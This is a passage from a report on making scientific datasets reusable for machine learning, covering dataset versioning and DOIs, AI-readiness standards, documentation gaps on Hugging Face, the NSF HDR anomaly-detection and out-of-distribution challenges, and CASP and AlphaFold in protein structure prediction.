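Datasets change, and researchers who want to repeat a result need the exact data behind it. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends a three-part version number, such as 1.0.0, and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. If a single temperature in the file changes, the code changes too, so a user can tell that the file is not the one described.

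If the 12 stations are still recording, the university could keep one file per year and declare the dataset "live". Each file gets a checksum once its year ends. Adding new readings doesn't require a new version number, but correcting existing ones does, for example if someone discovers that a second station also used Fahrenheit in 2014.

The DOI should come last. To get one, the owner presses a button in the dataset's settings and agrees to let Hugging Face share their name with DataCite, the organisation that issues the identifier. The DOI applies to the dataset as it stands at that moment, so a later version needs a new one. ABC Center's *DOI Generation*, a guide for researchers at an institute that publishes data on the Hub, calls the process very simple but warns them not to take it lightly, because the old version will stay online permanently. The institute's senior data scientist or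 its leadership must approve the request first.

Other repositories handle versions differently. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each version of a record its own DOI and adds another that covers all versions, according to its *DOI versioning* page. Under this system, a hydrologist could cite the exact version of the river dataset behind a result, and a newspaper could cite the dataset as a whole.

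### Whether the result counts as AI-ready

People use "AI-ready" to mean quite different things. Hugging Face's *Ingesting Datasets* recommends uploading data to the Hub to publish "AI-ready datasets", which are easy to load, process and use for training. The data needs little more than a supported format and a usable structure, such as clearly defined columns. Akhtar and colleagues prefer "ML-ready" (for machine learning), meaning that software can load the dataset directly using its metadata. The required fields in the Croissant metadata format include a name, a description, a creator, a licence, a date of publication and a list of files.

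*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first appeared in 2023) presents a more demanding list, the Documentation Test Sheet. It has 39 items, and a dataset earns a point for each item its documentation covers. The items include who paid for the dataset and how its creators handle old versions.

Suppose that the university has uploaded a single table but made one of four mistakes. The three standards would treat it as follows.

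| Mistake | Hugging Face's use of "AI-ready" | Croissant's required fields | Documentation Test Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Loses a point |
| No explanation of −999 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Loses a point |
| One station in Fahrenheit | Acceptable | Acceptable | No item on units |
| Same stations in training and test data | Acceptable | Acceptable | Earns a point if the card recommends this division |

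Even the test sheet measures only whether the information is present. If the card wrongly stated that no readings were missing, it would still earn the point. Rondina and colleagues intended the sheet as a first check, before anyone checks whether the documentation is correct.

The Oak Ridge team's definition requires data to be cleaned and checked in a way that suits the field, so it would exclude the −999 and the Fahrenheit station. The German framework for environmental data would require the university to state how many readings are missing and what it did about them. These standards are better, but applying them takes somebody who knows about rivers, whereas a program can check thousands of datasets for a licence overnight. Organisers of a data challenge who want to report a large number of AI-ready datasets will be tempted to use this kind of automated check, which would miss three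 of these four mistakes.

### How well people document datasets on the Hub

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) found in *Studying AI Act Mentions* that 71.1% of the Hub's public datasets had a card in September 2026 (731,062 of 1,028,533). They checked only that the card file existed, so a card with nothing useful in it counts too. A smaller audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), had a roughly similar result, with no card file in 34.7% of its 3,338 datasets.

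The same audit found no separate licence file in 96.5% of the datasets. That figure overstates how many lack a licence, because people on the Hub can put it in the card instead. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 27.6% of the Hub's datasets declared a licence that software could read. Many owners probably don't mind if others use their data, but a cautious university or company can't assume that.

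The cards often leave out where the data came from. Kapitsaki looked only at datasets that had a card, were open to everyone and had at least 500 downloads, so they should be better than average. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that she found 3.47% of these 11,682 datasets (about 400) described their source data and 6.81% (about 800) had a section on biases and limitations. Her largely automated analysis may have missed sources that a card mentions in passing, but even if several times as many datasets described their source data, they would still be a small minority.

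*The Operationalization Gap* (Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues, 2026) audited 29,000 dataset descriptions from Hugging Face and Zenodo, a general research repository. The audit checked for a named person or body responsible for the data, a statement of its origin, and references that let a reader trace it. Datasets with all three were exceptionally rare on both platforms. On Hugging Face, owners disclosed more about datasets that people had used to train models, but even these rarely had complete information.

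Some of the information missing from dataset cards is in the papers that introduce the datasets. Arda and colleagues checked 602 such papers, mostly for datasets with many downloads on the Hub, against 30 Croissant fields. On average the papers covered 19.2 of these, or 64%. More than 90% of the papers discussed the dataset's limitations, compared with 6.81% of the cards in Kapitsaki's sample. The two samples differ, and for 500 of the papers a language model extracted the information without human review. Still, many researchers seem to describe the limitations in their paper but not on the page where people download the data.

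Copying won't help with everything, because fewer than a quarter of the papers explained what data was missing or said when the researchers collected the data. River data needs both. A temperature is of little use without a date, and an unexplained gap could mean a broken sensor or a frozen river.

Older studies found a similar pattern, although the Hub was much smaller then and has changed since. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) covered 321 dataset cards. On average, people had at least partly filled in 68% of the section that describes the dataset, but only 17% of the section on how it was made and 9% of the one on its biases and social effects. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had every section that Hugging Face suggests, compared with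 7.9% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or people may document popular datasets more carefully. A newly published river dataset starts with no downloads, so it has no users to report problems with its card.

Rondina and colleagues compared 25 popular datasets from each of four platforms. None of the 25 on the Hub had information about missing values, but all 25 on OpenML did, and so did 22 of the 25 in a repository run by the University of California, Irvine. Part of the reason may be that the Hub then held mostly text, where missing values matter less than in tables of measurements. But Rondina and colleagues also noticed that people supply a fact when the platform has a place for it and mostly leave it out otherwise. A group of universities would therefore probably get more of this information by agreeing on a card template for measurements,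 with a line each for units, missing values and dates, than by asking researchers to document their data well.

### What a general format leaves out

Croissant has to work for photographs, speech and protein measurements, so it leaves out some details that a particular discipline needs. Its standard properties for a column include the data type and the source file, but not the unit of measurement or the code for a missing value. The university can explain in a sentence that temperatures are in Celsius and use an optional field for a note on missing data. A person will understand both, but a program that loads the table may ignore them.

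Croissant lets publishers borrow terms from other vocabularies. The university could link its temperature column to a standard definition of water temperature and take a property for units from a scientific vocabulary. But the specification leaves it to the user's software to interpret them. Software for hydrologists might recognize the unit, while a general program for training models would probably load the numbers and ignore it. So it is safest to convert all the temperatures to one unit before publishing, even when the metadata is good.

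File formats present the same problem. Many ocean and climate scientists use NetCDF, a format that can store the units, the position on a grid and the missing-value code together with the numbers. Hugging Face does not list NetCDF as a natively supported format. A researcher can convert a NetCDF file into a Parquet table, which more machine learning software can read, but has to take care to carry this information over, or the "AI-ready" file may lose the description that the original contained.

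Specialist repositories deal with this partly by employing people. BCO-DMO, a repository for ocean research, curates the datasets it publishes and has issued DOIs for them since 2011, long before current data services existed, according to its *Our Rationale for Dataset DOIs* (2026). A curator who knows the ocean can ask whether a temperature is the sensor's original reading or has been corrected for pressure, which matters in deep water. A general platform with a million datasets can't ask every owner such questions. Dryad, a repository for many fields, also reviews what researchers deposit, but according to ABC Center it requires them to give up all rights to the data. The water company might well refuse, and the university would then have to publish data from ten stations instead of twelve.

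However, the gaps in the proteomics and microbiome repositories show that being specialised is not enough. Someone with the right knowledge probably has to look at each dataset before it goes online, and a free platform saves money by not paying curators to do this.

A university can deposit the full record with a specialist repository, put a Parquet copy on the Hub for machine learning researchers, and use Croissant to link the copy to the original. The main risk is that the two versions stop matching. If a curator corrects the Fahrenheit readings in the original, somebody must also update the copy, or people will keep training models on data that wrongly records river temperatures as high as 59 °C.

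## The National Science Foundation machine learning challenges

The closest precedent for the ProtoStar Challenge is a pair of machine learning contests that university researchers ran with support from the US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds basic research. The foundation's Harnessing the Data Revolution (HDR) programme has five institutes that bring data science to different groups of fields, and three of them organised the contests. A3D3 develops fast AI methods for subjects such as physics and neuroscience, Imageomics uses images to study the traits of living things, and iHARP works on the polar regions.

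Like ProtoStar's partners, these institutes draw on several universities and want outsiders to use open scientific data. But the institutes prepared the data themselves and contestants built models with it, so the contests can't show whether a crowd would be good at cleaning datasets. The contests are better evidence of how much work a shared contest takes and what people do with the data afterward.

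### Anomaly detection in the first year

The first contest was about anomaly detection. Campolongo, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science*, define an anomaly as something rare that matches neither ordinary instrument noise nor any known signal. Anomalies are hard for models to find because models learn from examples, and there are no examples of something that hasn't been seen before. The organisers got round this by hiding anomalies that they had identified using information the contestants didn't have. All five institutes worked on datasets, but the organisers kept only three so that contestants could use the same kinds of methods on each.

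The astrophysics task used gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. The two LIGO detectors in the United States have arms several kilometres long, and they measure changes in the arms' length that are thousands of times smaller than a proton. Physicists can find colliding black holes by comparing the data with calculated waveforms. This doesn't work for sources they can't model well, such as collapsing stars, from which nobody has yet detected a gravitational wave.

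The organisers therefore added simulated signals, including generic bursts that stood in for unknown sources, to real noise from roughly the first 71 minutes of an observing run in 2019. The models received about 50 milliseconds of data at a time from both detectors. A real wave should appear in both with a similar shape and almost no delay, while a local disturbance usually appears in only one.

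The genomics task used two toxic butterfly species from Central and South America, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, which have evolved to look alike. The resemblance helps predators learn to avoid both. Each species has many subspecies with different wing patterns, and these subspecies sometimes interbreed where they meet. Their hybrid offspring counted as the anomalies. The organisers used DNA to establish which butterflies were hybrids, but contestants had only photographs.

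Nobody can collect examples of every possible cross, since even ten subspecies could produce 45 hybrids. The training images therefore included only one kind of hybrid, the *H. erato* cross with the most photographs. According to Imageomics' *Harnessing the Data Revolution (HDR) Anomaly ML Challenge*, the organisers graded models separately on that hybrid, on other *H. erato* hybrids that were not in the training images, and on hybrids of the lookalike species.

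iHARP's polar science task was actually about the US East Coast. Contestants had 20 years of records from 12 tide stations, together with satellite maps of sea level in the North Atlantic. From such maps, their models had to work out on which days of the next ten years the water at each station passed a flood threshold. The tide gauges supplied the right answers. Because the sea is rising, a model that had learned how often floods happened in the training years would probably predict too few for the later decade.

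### How the organisers ran and scored the entries

Campolongo and colleagues applied the FAIR principles to the whole contest as well as to the data. They published the contest's code and gave everyone the same software container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Contestants who needed other software could use only open-source packages from an approved list, though they could ask the organisers to add more. They also had to publish their training code and finished models. These rules made extra work for everyone, but they let other people rerun and check a winning method.

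Each team submitted a trained model rather than a list of answers. Codabench, an open-source platform for such contests, managed the entries, and a computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran them on data the teams never saw. The organisers used one hidden dataset for the public leaderboard during the contest and saved another to choose the winner.

They needed the extra dataset because a team that tries many models will eventually get lucky. Suppose a team has 100 versions of a model, and each would detect 80% of anomalies in the long run. On a test with 100 anomalies, chance alone will typically move a version's result about four points up or down, and the best of the 100 versions will detect around 90. The team will naturally pick that version, but on fresh data it will fall back to about 80. (The example assumes that the versions make unrelated mistakes. Real versions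 of a model have more in common, so the lucky gain would be smaller.)

The scoring rule for gravitational waves fixes the number of false alarms and then counts the signals that a model misses. For example, a test might have 1,000 segments of ordinary noise and 100 segments with a signal. The model gives each segment a score, and a high score means "ordinary". The organisers' program sets a threshold so that 900 of the ordinary segments (90%) score at or above it, and the other 100 become false alarms. If 12 of the 100 signals also score at or above the threshold, the model has missed them, and its result is 12% (lower is better).

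This result is the share of anomalies that the model missed. Campolongo and colleagues call it the false positive rate because they treat ordinary cases as the "positive" ones. The butterfly and sea-level tasks used a stricter threshold of 95%, so only 5% of ordinary cases became false alarms.

For the sea-level task they also list the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed floods. If a model predicts 25 flood days and 15 of them happen, its precision is 60%. If there were 20 flood days in all, it found 75% of them. The F1 score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a model that never predicts a flood will be right on most days.

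More than 600 teams took part across the three tasks. The prize pool was $2,500, according to HDR ML Challenge, the organising team. That is about $4 a team, so money can't have been the main attraction, but publicity probably helped. Universities held about ten local hackathons to launch the contest, according to iHARP's *NSF HDR Machine Learning Challenge* (2025), and the organisers presented the awards in March 2025 at a workshop alongside a large AI conference in Philadelphia.

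The winning gravitational-wave team reported a true negative rate of 98.3% on the final hidden data, which in the organisers' terms would mean that it missed fewer than two signals in a hundred. Its rate during development was 97.1%, so it hadn't simply adapted to the leaderboard. One of the leading butterfly teams reasoned that hybrids differ from their parents in similar ways in both species, so it altered the colours of its training images to imitate the lookalikes. It finished the development phase in second place.

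### Unfamiliar conditions in the second year

The second contest opened in autumn 2025. Its subject was modelling out of distribution, which means making predictions under conditions absent from the training data. The organisers explain in HDR ML Challenge's *Scientific Modeling out of distribution (Scientific-Mood) ML Challenge* that models are very effective at finding patterns within the range of their training data, but scientists often need predictions beyond it. Ohio State University (2025), which hosted the launch, described the aim as AI that remains reliable when places, seasons or instruments change.

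In the beetle task, a model had to estimate how dry a place had been from photographs of the ground beetles that lived there. The beetles came from the National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), which collects specimens at field sites across the United States. According to NEON (2026), researchers suspect that drought leaves slight traces in the insects, such as asymmetry, that people overlook. The correct answers were a drought index's values over the previous 30 days, one year and two years.

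People from several institutions prepared this data. Two interns photographed whole trays of pinned beetles, and software cut the photos into images of individual beetles. Some trays mixed species or years, so the team relied on the individual records for each beetle's species and year. A NEON scientist extracted drought values from satellite and weather data, and the team matched them to each beetle by site and date. Each value covers a square about 4 kilometres across, so a beetle from a damp hollow has the same drought label as one from a dry ridge nearby.

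Imageomics' *Beetles as Sentinel Taxa*, the dataset's card, explains how the organisers made the test progressively harder. They excluded some regions from the training data entirely, along with any beetle species found only there. In each remaining region with more than one site, they held one site back. Models were therefore tested on new sites in familiar regions and on unfamiliar regions. This is the same precaution as dividing the river readings by station, but applied to both sites and regions.

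Comparing a model's error at new sites in familiar regions with its error in unfamiliar regions is more informative than an overall score. The drought index has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so always predicting 0 ("normal for this place") gives an average error of about 0.8. A model with an average error of 0.5 at new sites in familiar regions has learned something. If its average error is 1.1 in unfamiliar regions, it does worse there than always predicting 0, and an ecologist shouldn't use it to monitor drought in a new region.

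The neural task used recordings from electrodes in the brains of two monkeys. Models had to predict the future activity of a group of neurons from its recent activity. The organisers hope that such models will help people control artificial limbs with brain signals. These limbs have to keep working even though electrodes shift and the signals they pick up can differ from one day to the next.

The flood task again used East Coast data, this time 70 years of sea-level records from ten stations. Models had to forecast the number and dates of minor floods over the next 14 days, and the organisers tested them on two hidden stations. Scores depended on the dates, the number of floods and how close the water came to the threshold. The number alone would not be enough, because a model could predict the right number of floods but date them a week too early, and a town that relied on it would put up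 its barriers at the wrong time.

Entries ran on the National Research Platform, a network of computers that research institutions share, and Ohio State University announced a higher limit of ten submissions a day. At that rate, a team could test more than 1,200 versions between the start of October and the closing date of January 31, 2026. The higher limit helps beginners, who need several attempts to get a model running, but it also gives experienced teams more chances to score well by luck. The organisers of the beetle task kept half of the test data for the final ranking, which limits this effect.

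The organisers also worked to bring in beginners. Taiwan had its own leaderboard and awards, with teaching assistants at local hackathons, and the global prizes included $4,000 in cash, according to HDR ML Challenge (2025). NEON helped to host a virtual hackathon in February that drew 15 people, mostly students of ecology, computer science or data science. NEON reports that several of them later entered the contest.

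They announced the winners on March 6, 2026 and presented the awards in Washington in April. iHARP named Dony Darmawan Putra the winner of the flood task. Its announcement doesn't include a score, and a first place alone doesn't show whether the winning forecasts are better than those a coastal town already has.

### What the contests left behind

The most lasting product is probably the data. The beetle dataset, Imageomics' *sentinel-beetles*, is on the Hugging Face Hub with a DOI and a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. Its unusually good dataset card explains how the staff caught, chose and photographed the beetles, and which ones are missing.

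The dataset was deliberately incomplete during the contest. The organisers disguised the names of the sites and regions so that contestants couldn't look up the weather, and advised scientists to wait before using the data for anything else. Scientists who want to reuse the data need to know where and when each beetle was caught. The organisers promised to restore this information afterwards and to add the small beetles they had left out. Once the contest closed, Imageomics released the hidden test files, including the drought values. This makes the data more useful for research, but nobody can use those files for a secret test again.

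Other researchers have begun to use the contest data. To test whether patterns from particle physics would help in unrelated fields, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation*, trained a small model on 20 million particle collisions and then tried it on gravitational waves, floods and monkey neurons. To fit these data to the model, they summarised each time series with six numbers that play roughly the same roles as the six measurements of a particle's track.

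For gravitational waves and floods, the model did better with its particle training than the same network with random weights, especially when it had few labelled examples. But its overall performance was modest, and well below that of methods designed for those fields. Its gravitational-wave task was also easier than the one the original contestants faced, because Wu and colleagues treated it as ordinary classification and gave the model labelled examples of the "unexpected" signals.

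Its neural forecasts look more impressive, with an R² of about 0.89 for both monkeys. This means that the squared errors were about 11% as large as they would have been if the model had always predicted the average. But Wu and colleagues don't report how well the same network does on this task without the particle training, so the result doesn't show that the training helped. A forecast that repeats the last value might also score well if neural activity changes slowly.

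This reuse took little negotiation because the data was public and already in a form that a model could read. It was not entirely independent, though, because Julia Gonski, who led the work, is also one of the many scientists who endorsed the organisers' paper on the first contest. A better measure of success would be how often people with no connection to the institutes use the data over the next few years.

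### When a better score is a scientific finding

Small differences between leading teams often mean very little. The *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*, a separate contest in particle physics, asked teams to measure a quantity and state how uncertain they were. After extensive tests on new held-out data, the organisers found no significant difference between the top two teams and declared them joint winners, according to FAIR Universe's *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*. The third team was clearly behind. If the organisers had relied on the leaderboard alone, they would have given one team a gold medal for a difference that could easily have been luck.

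A large and reliable gain can still be of little use if the score measures the wrong thing. The gravitational-wave contest allowed false alarms on 10% of ordinary segments. A day contains about 1.7 million 50-millisecond segments, so a detector running all day at this setting would produce about 170,000 false alarms. Physicists would have to set a far stricter threshold, which might change how the models rank. For example, one model might catch 98% of signals at the contest's threshold but only 20% at the stricter one, while another might catch 94% at the contest's threshold and 60% at the stricter one. The second model would be more useful to physicists, even though it would rank lower in the contest.

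The organisers also removed glitches, which are brief instrument faults, from the background data. Glitches are among the main things a real search has to distinguish from a wave. The signals were simulated, so even a perfect score would only identify a method that might be worth running on years of real data. Any discovery about the universe would come from that search.

Butterfly curators can tolerate false alarms much better. Suppose a museum has 1,000 ordinary butterflies and 10 hybrids, and a model at the contest's 95% setting finds 8 of the hybrids. It will also flag about 50 ordinary butterflies. The museum can then run DNA tests on 58 specimens instead of 1,010, but it will miss two hybrids. The model could save biologists a great deal of work, and they can check it directly on another collection, though its results aren't a discovery about evolution either.

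The beetle task comes closest to testing a scientific hypothesis, but a good score wouldn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Contestants' models received the beetles' species names as well as their pictures, so a model could do well by learning which species appear in dry periods, without detecting any change in their bodies.

The collection rules make this more likely. When staff caught fewer than ten beetles of one kind on a plot on a given date, they pinned them all, but they put larger catches in bulk storage, where nobody photographed them. If a plot normally yields 15 beetles of a common species and a drought cuts that to six, the species will appear in the photographs only when conditions are dry. A model can then predict the drought just by recognising the species, which tells an ecologist no more than counting the beetles would.

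Imageomics discloses the pinning rule on the dataset card, so researchers can design a test that avoids the problem. They could withhold the species names and compare beetles of a single species, from the same site, in wet and dry years. If a model could still identify which beetles had lived through a drought, that would be good evidence that drought affects their bodies, and biologists could then look for the features the model had used.

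## Protein structure prediction: public data and a recurring test

Unlike the more recent National Science Foundation contests, protein science has a long enough record to show what shared data and a shared test can do over decades. Researchers have deposited measured protein structures in a public archive since 1971, and since 1994 they have competed every two years to predict new ones. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Two of its creators later shared half of a Nobel Prize. Supporters of open data often take AlphaFold 2's success as proof that good public data leads to breakthroughs, and Channing and Ghosh use the contest as their main precedent.

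A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Their order, the protein's sequence, is easy to read from DNA. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, but measuring that shape is slow. In the oldest method, crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. Chen writes in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that a single structure can take years. Biologists have therefore long wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence.

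### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) began with seven structures and now holds more than 200,000. It grew partly because most journals that publish new structures require authors to deposit them in the archive. Since 2008 crystallographers have also had to deposit the measurements they used to determine the atoms' positions, so that others can check whether the data supports the structure.

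Every entry is available in one format, mmCIF, and a public dictionary defines each item in it. For each atom, the file gives the element, the amino acid it belongs to and three coordinates, always in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A program that can read one entry can therefore read nearly all of them, and nobody has to work out which units each laboratory used.

Depositors also have to pass the archive's own checks. Software looks for possible errors, such as atoms impossibly close together. A biocurator, a specialist on the archive's staff, then compares the sequence with reference databases, checks the identity of any small molecules and sends questions back to the depositor. Each entry comes with a public validation report, so users can judge how far to trust it. The PDB's checks cover most of what someone needs to train a prediction model, which matters because researchers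 in the microbiome audit seemed to supply little beyond what somebody checked.

The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), the partnership that runs the archive, also offers time-stamped copies of it, according to wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026). Researchers can use these copies to train a model only on structures that were public by a certain date and test it on later ones.

### How CASP tests predictions

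The contest is called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded it to find out which prediction methods worked. The main difficulty was that anyone can "predict" an already public structure by adjusting a method until it gives the known answer, even without meaning to cheat.

CASP's organisers therefore ask laboratories for structures that they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. CASP's *Questions and Answers* explains that a scientist who deposits a structure in the PDB can tick a box to offer it to CASP, and the archive then withholds it, currently for eight weeks. The organisers publish only the protein's sequence. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structure. According to CASP (2026), assessors can't compete in the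 part of the contest they judge.

The laboratories aren't paid for sharing their unpublished structures, but the organisers invite them to co-author papers about the results. In 2024, 56 groups from 15 countries suggested 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2026). CASP collected about 1,300 structures over its first sixteen rounds. Each round uses new proteins, so a team can't gradually adapt its method to a hidden test set, as it could in a contest that allows ten submissions a day.

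Assessors have long scored single proteins with the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and, using one carbon atom from each amino acid, calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. The usual version of the score is the average of the four percentages. For example, if a prediction for a protein with 100 amino acids puts 60 atoms within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å, its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82. The limits range from strict to generous, since neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart.

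A simple average of the errors can mislead, though it would be easier to explain. Suppose one prediction places 90 of the 100 amino acids 0.5 Å out of place and a loose tail of ten amino acids 30 Å out. Another places every amino acid 3 Å out. The second looks better on average error, at 3 Å compared with 3.45 Å, but its GDT score is 50 and the first prediction's is 90. Most biologists would prefer the first, since it gets nearly the whole protein right.

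### AlphaFold 2 and the rounds since

Chen reports that scores generally stayed between the 30s and the 50s until 2020. A score at the bottom of that range means the prediction looks nothing like the real protein. Proteins with close relatives in the archive were easier to predict, because teams could copy the relative's shape. CASP says that in 2018 teams got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time. In 2020 the median score of the best predictions passed 90.

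AlphaFold 2 starts by looking up related sequences from other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one makes a matching change in the other more likely to survive. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it has learned from measured structures and produces coordinates for the protein. AlphaFold 2 then refines the result by feeding it back through the network several times.

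Two years later, teams that built on AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. Progress since then has been slower. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 round, which drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions. For single proteins, the best predictions were hardly more accurate than in 2022, probably because they already match the measured structures about as closely as measurement error allows. In three cases, an assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to the measured structures.

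Other problems remained hard in 2024:

- **Antibodies.** Scores were poor for three of the eight targets in which an antibody, or a smaller relative of one, grips another molecule. An antibody and its target have not evolved together, so the clues from related sequences are missing.
- **RNA.** This relative of DNA also folds into complicated shapes. Nearly all predictions were poor unless the archive held a similar structure to copy, and AI methods did no better than older ones based on physics.
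- **Changing shapes.** Many proteins switch between shapes as they work. Assessors counted five of ten such targets as partial successes, but only one prediction was accurate for a shape that nobody had seen before.
- **Drug binding.** Teams had to rank compounds by how strongly they bind to a protein. Their rankings had a correlation of only 0.42, which means that they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. A second attempt, with the measured structures in hand, was no better.

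Predictions of where a drug molecule sits on a protein were better, but how much better depends on the error allowed. Computational researchers usually count an error of up to 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want an error of no more than 1 Å. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 version, achieved that for only about half of the targets, and most of these targets were fairly easy because the archive already held similar compounds.

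The organisers of the 2026 round therefore looked for harder targets. As a rule of thumb, a structure that AlphaFold 3 could model well probably wasn't difficult enough. Teams met in Rome at the end of November to discuss the results. A joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (roughly, "Chinese team takes several first places in an international protein structure contest"). The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their results. The report relies on the supercomputing centre's own account and gives ranks but no accuracy scores. A team can finish first in a category where every team did badly, so the ranks don't show whether anyone has solved the antibody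 problem.

### Who pays for the contest

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported CASP for years. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and a project period that ended on May 31, 2025. The 2026 round still went ahead. CASP's website still names one of the NIH's institutes as its sponsor, but that doesn't establish that there is a new grant, so it is unclear who funds the contest now.

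The sum is small for what it supports. A centre at the University of California, Davis, handles all the submissions and runs the software that scores them, as *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes. But others provide much of what the contest needs. Laboratories have already paid for the measurements, and the assessors do what Kryshtafovych and colleagues call an enormous amount of work.

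The Protein Data Bank costs far more than CASP. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* reports $49.4 million in federal money for the archive's core operations. If that covers five years, a common length for such awards, it comes to nearly $10 million a year, about 15 times what the NIH paid CASP in 2024. The contest would have had nothing to build on without the archive, so a funder who paid only for a similar contest would probably be disappointed.

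### What data, contest, algorithm and computing power contributed

The case that the data mattered is strong. RNA offers a rough comparison, because RNA structures go into the PDB in the same format as protein structures and get the same kind of expert checks. CASP has tested RNA predictions since 2022, and AlphaFold 3 predicts both RNA and protein structures. One large difference is that RNA has far fewer examples, with only 116 of the more than 10,000 entries the PDB released in 2024 containing RNA alone. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason AI does badly on RNA, although they allow that RNA may also be a harder problem.

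The RNA entries are about as "AI-ready" as the protein entries, but there aren't enough of them. Better formatting and documentation can't fix the shortage, so somebody has to measure more structures. OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 structures of drug molecules bound to proteins in five years.

Even the newest AI systems rely on public data to predict protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on this task. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply when they couldn't.

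However, the data alone was not sufficient. The PDB passed 100,000 structures in 2014, and any team could download them, but no one used them to predict structures at this level until 2020. DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 and 2020, and the archive did not grow nearly enough in those two years to explain the improvement in its results. Most of the credit should probably go to the network's new design and the people who worked on it.

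Computing power also mattered, but it seems less decisive. DeepMind said in 2020 that training had taken a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, which was a lot for a university laboratory but modest for a large technology company. Extra computing power has not reliably improved predictions since. In the 2024 round, the MassiveFold group gave all teams about 8,000 computer-generated models for each of many targets. The models helped some weaker teams, but in general they did not bring predictions closer to the measured structures.

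The contest's contribution is the hardest to measure, because nobody can know what would have happened without it. CASP clearly didn't produce the breakthrough by itself, since it ran for 26 years before AlphaFold 2. Moult believes it saved researchers from wasting years on fashionable methods by showing plainly that some of them didn't work. It also attracted DeepMind. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* quotes Moult as saying that the company chose "a good problem where they could show whether they succeeded or not". CASP offered no prize money, so the prospect of a trustworthy result must have been a large part of the attraction.

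DeepMind could also fund a team to work on one problem for years, although AlphaFold brought Google little direct revenue. The company has since broken up the team, and some members have left. Moult doubts this will do much harm, because other groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold. That is a good argument for public data, since those groups could train on the same archive DeepMind used, but they could do so only after somebody had found a design that worked.

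### Conditions that many fields lack

Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, gave three reasons why the problem suited AI, according to Sosnick's (2023) commentary in *The Journal of Clinical Investigation*: the number of possible shapes to search was huge, the archive held more than 100,000 examples to learn from, and success was easy to measure. Most sciences have problems with huge numbers of possible answers, but the other two conditions are rarer.

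Protein structures are unusually easy to share because two laboratories that measure the same protein under similar conditions should get nearly the same coordinates, even if they measured it for different purposes. Microbiome data is harder to share because the microbes found in a sample depend on the person's health, diet and medicines and on how the laboratory processed the sample. A microbiome archive as uniform as the PDB would need many more facts about each deposit, and researchers would have to agree on which facts to record before collecting the samples.

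Protein researchers also had one question that most of them cared about, and it stayed the same for decades. By contrast, even the invented river dataset could serve two questions, each with its own test. Assuming that each protein has one correct structure was partly a simplification, because some proteins change shape, but it was accurate enough for many proteins to make progress possible.

CASP also needs a steady supply of unpublished protein structures to test predictions against. Structural biologists produce these in their ordinary work and can keep them secret for a few months. A climate scientist testing a 30-year forecast can't wait for the answer, so they have to use past records that the model may already have learned from.

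In June 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, an attempt to repeat CASP's success without decades of deposited data. Contestants had to predict how a human cell responds when researchers turn down one of its genes. The institute made its own dataset by doing this to 300 genes in human embryonic cells. It released the results for 150 genes for training, used 50 for a public leaderboard and kept 100 for the final ranking. Chen reports that the organisers had to think hard about scoring, because a cell's response changes the activity of thousands of genes, and biologists may reasonably disagree about which changes matter most.

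## Contests for describing and reusing existing data

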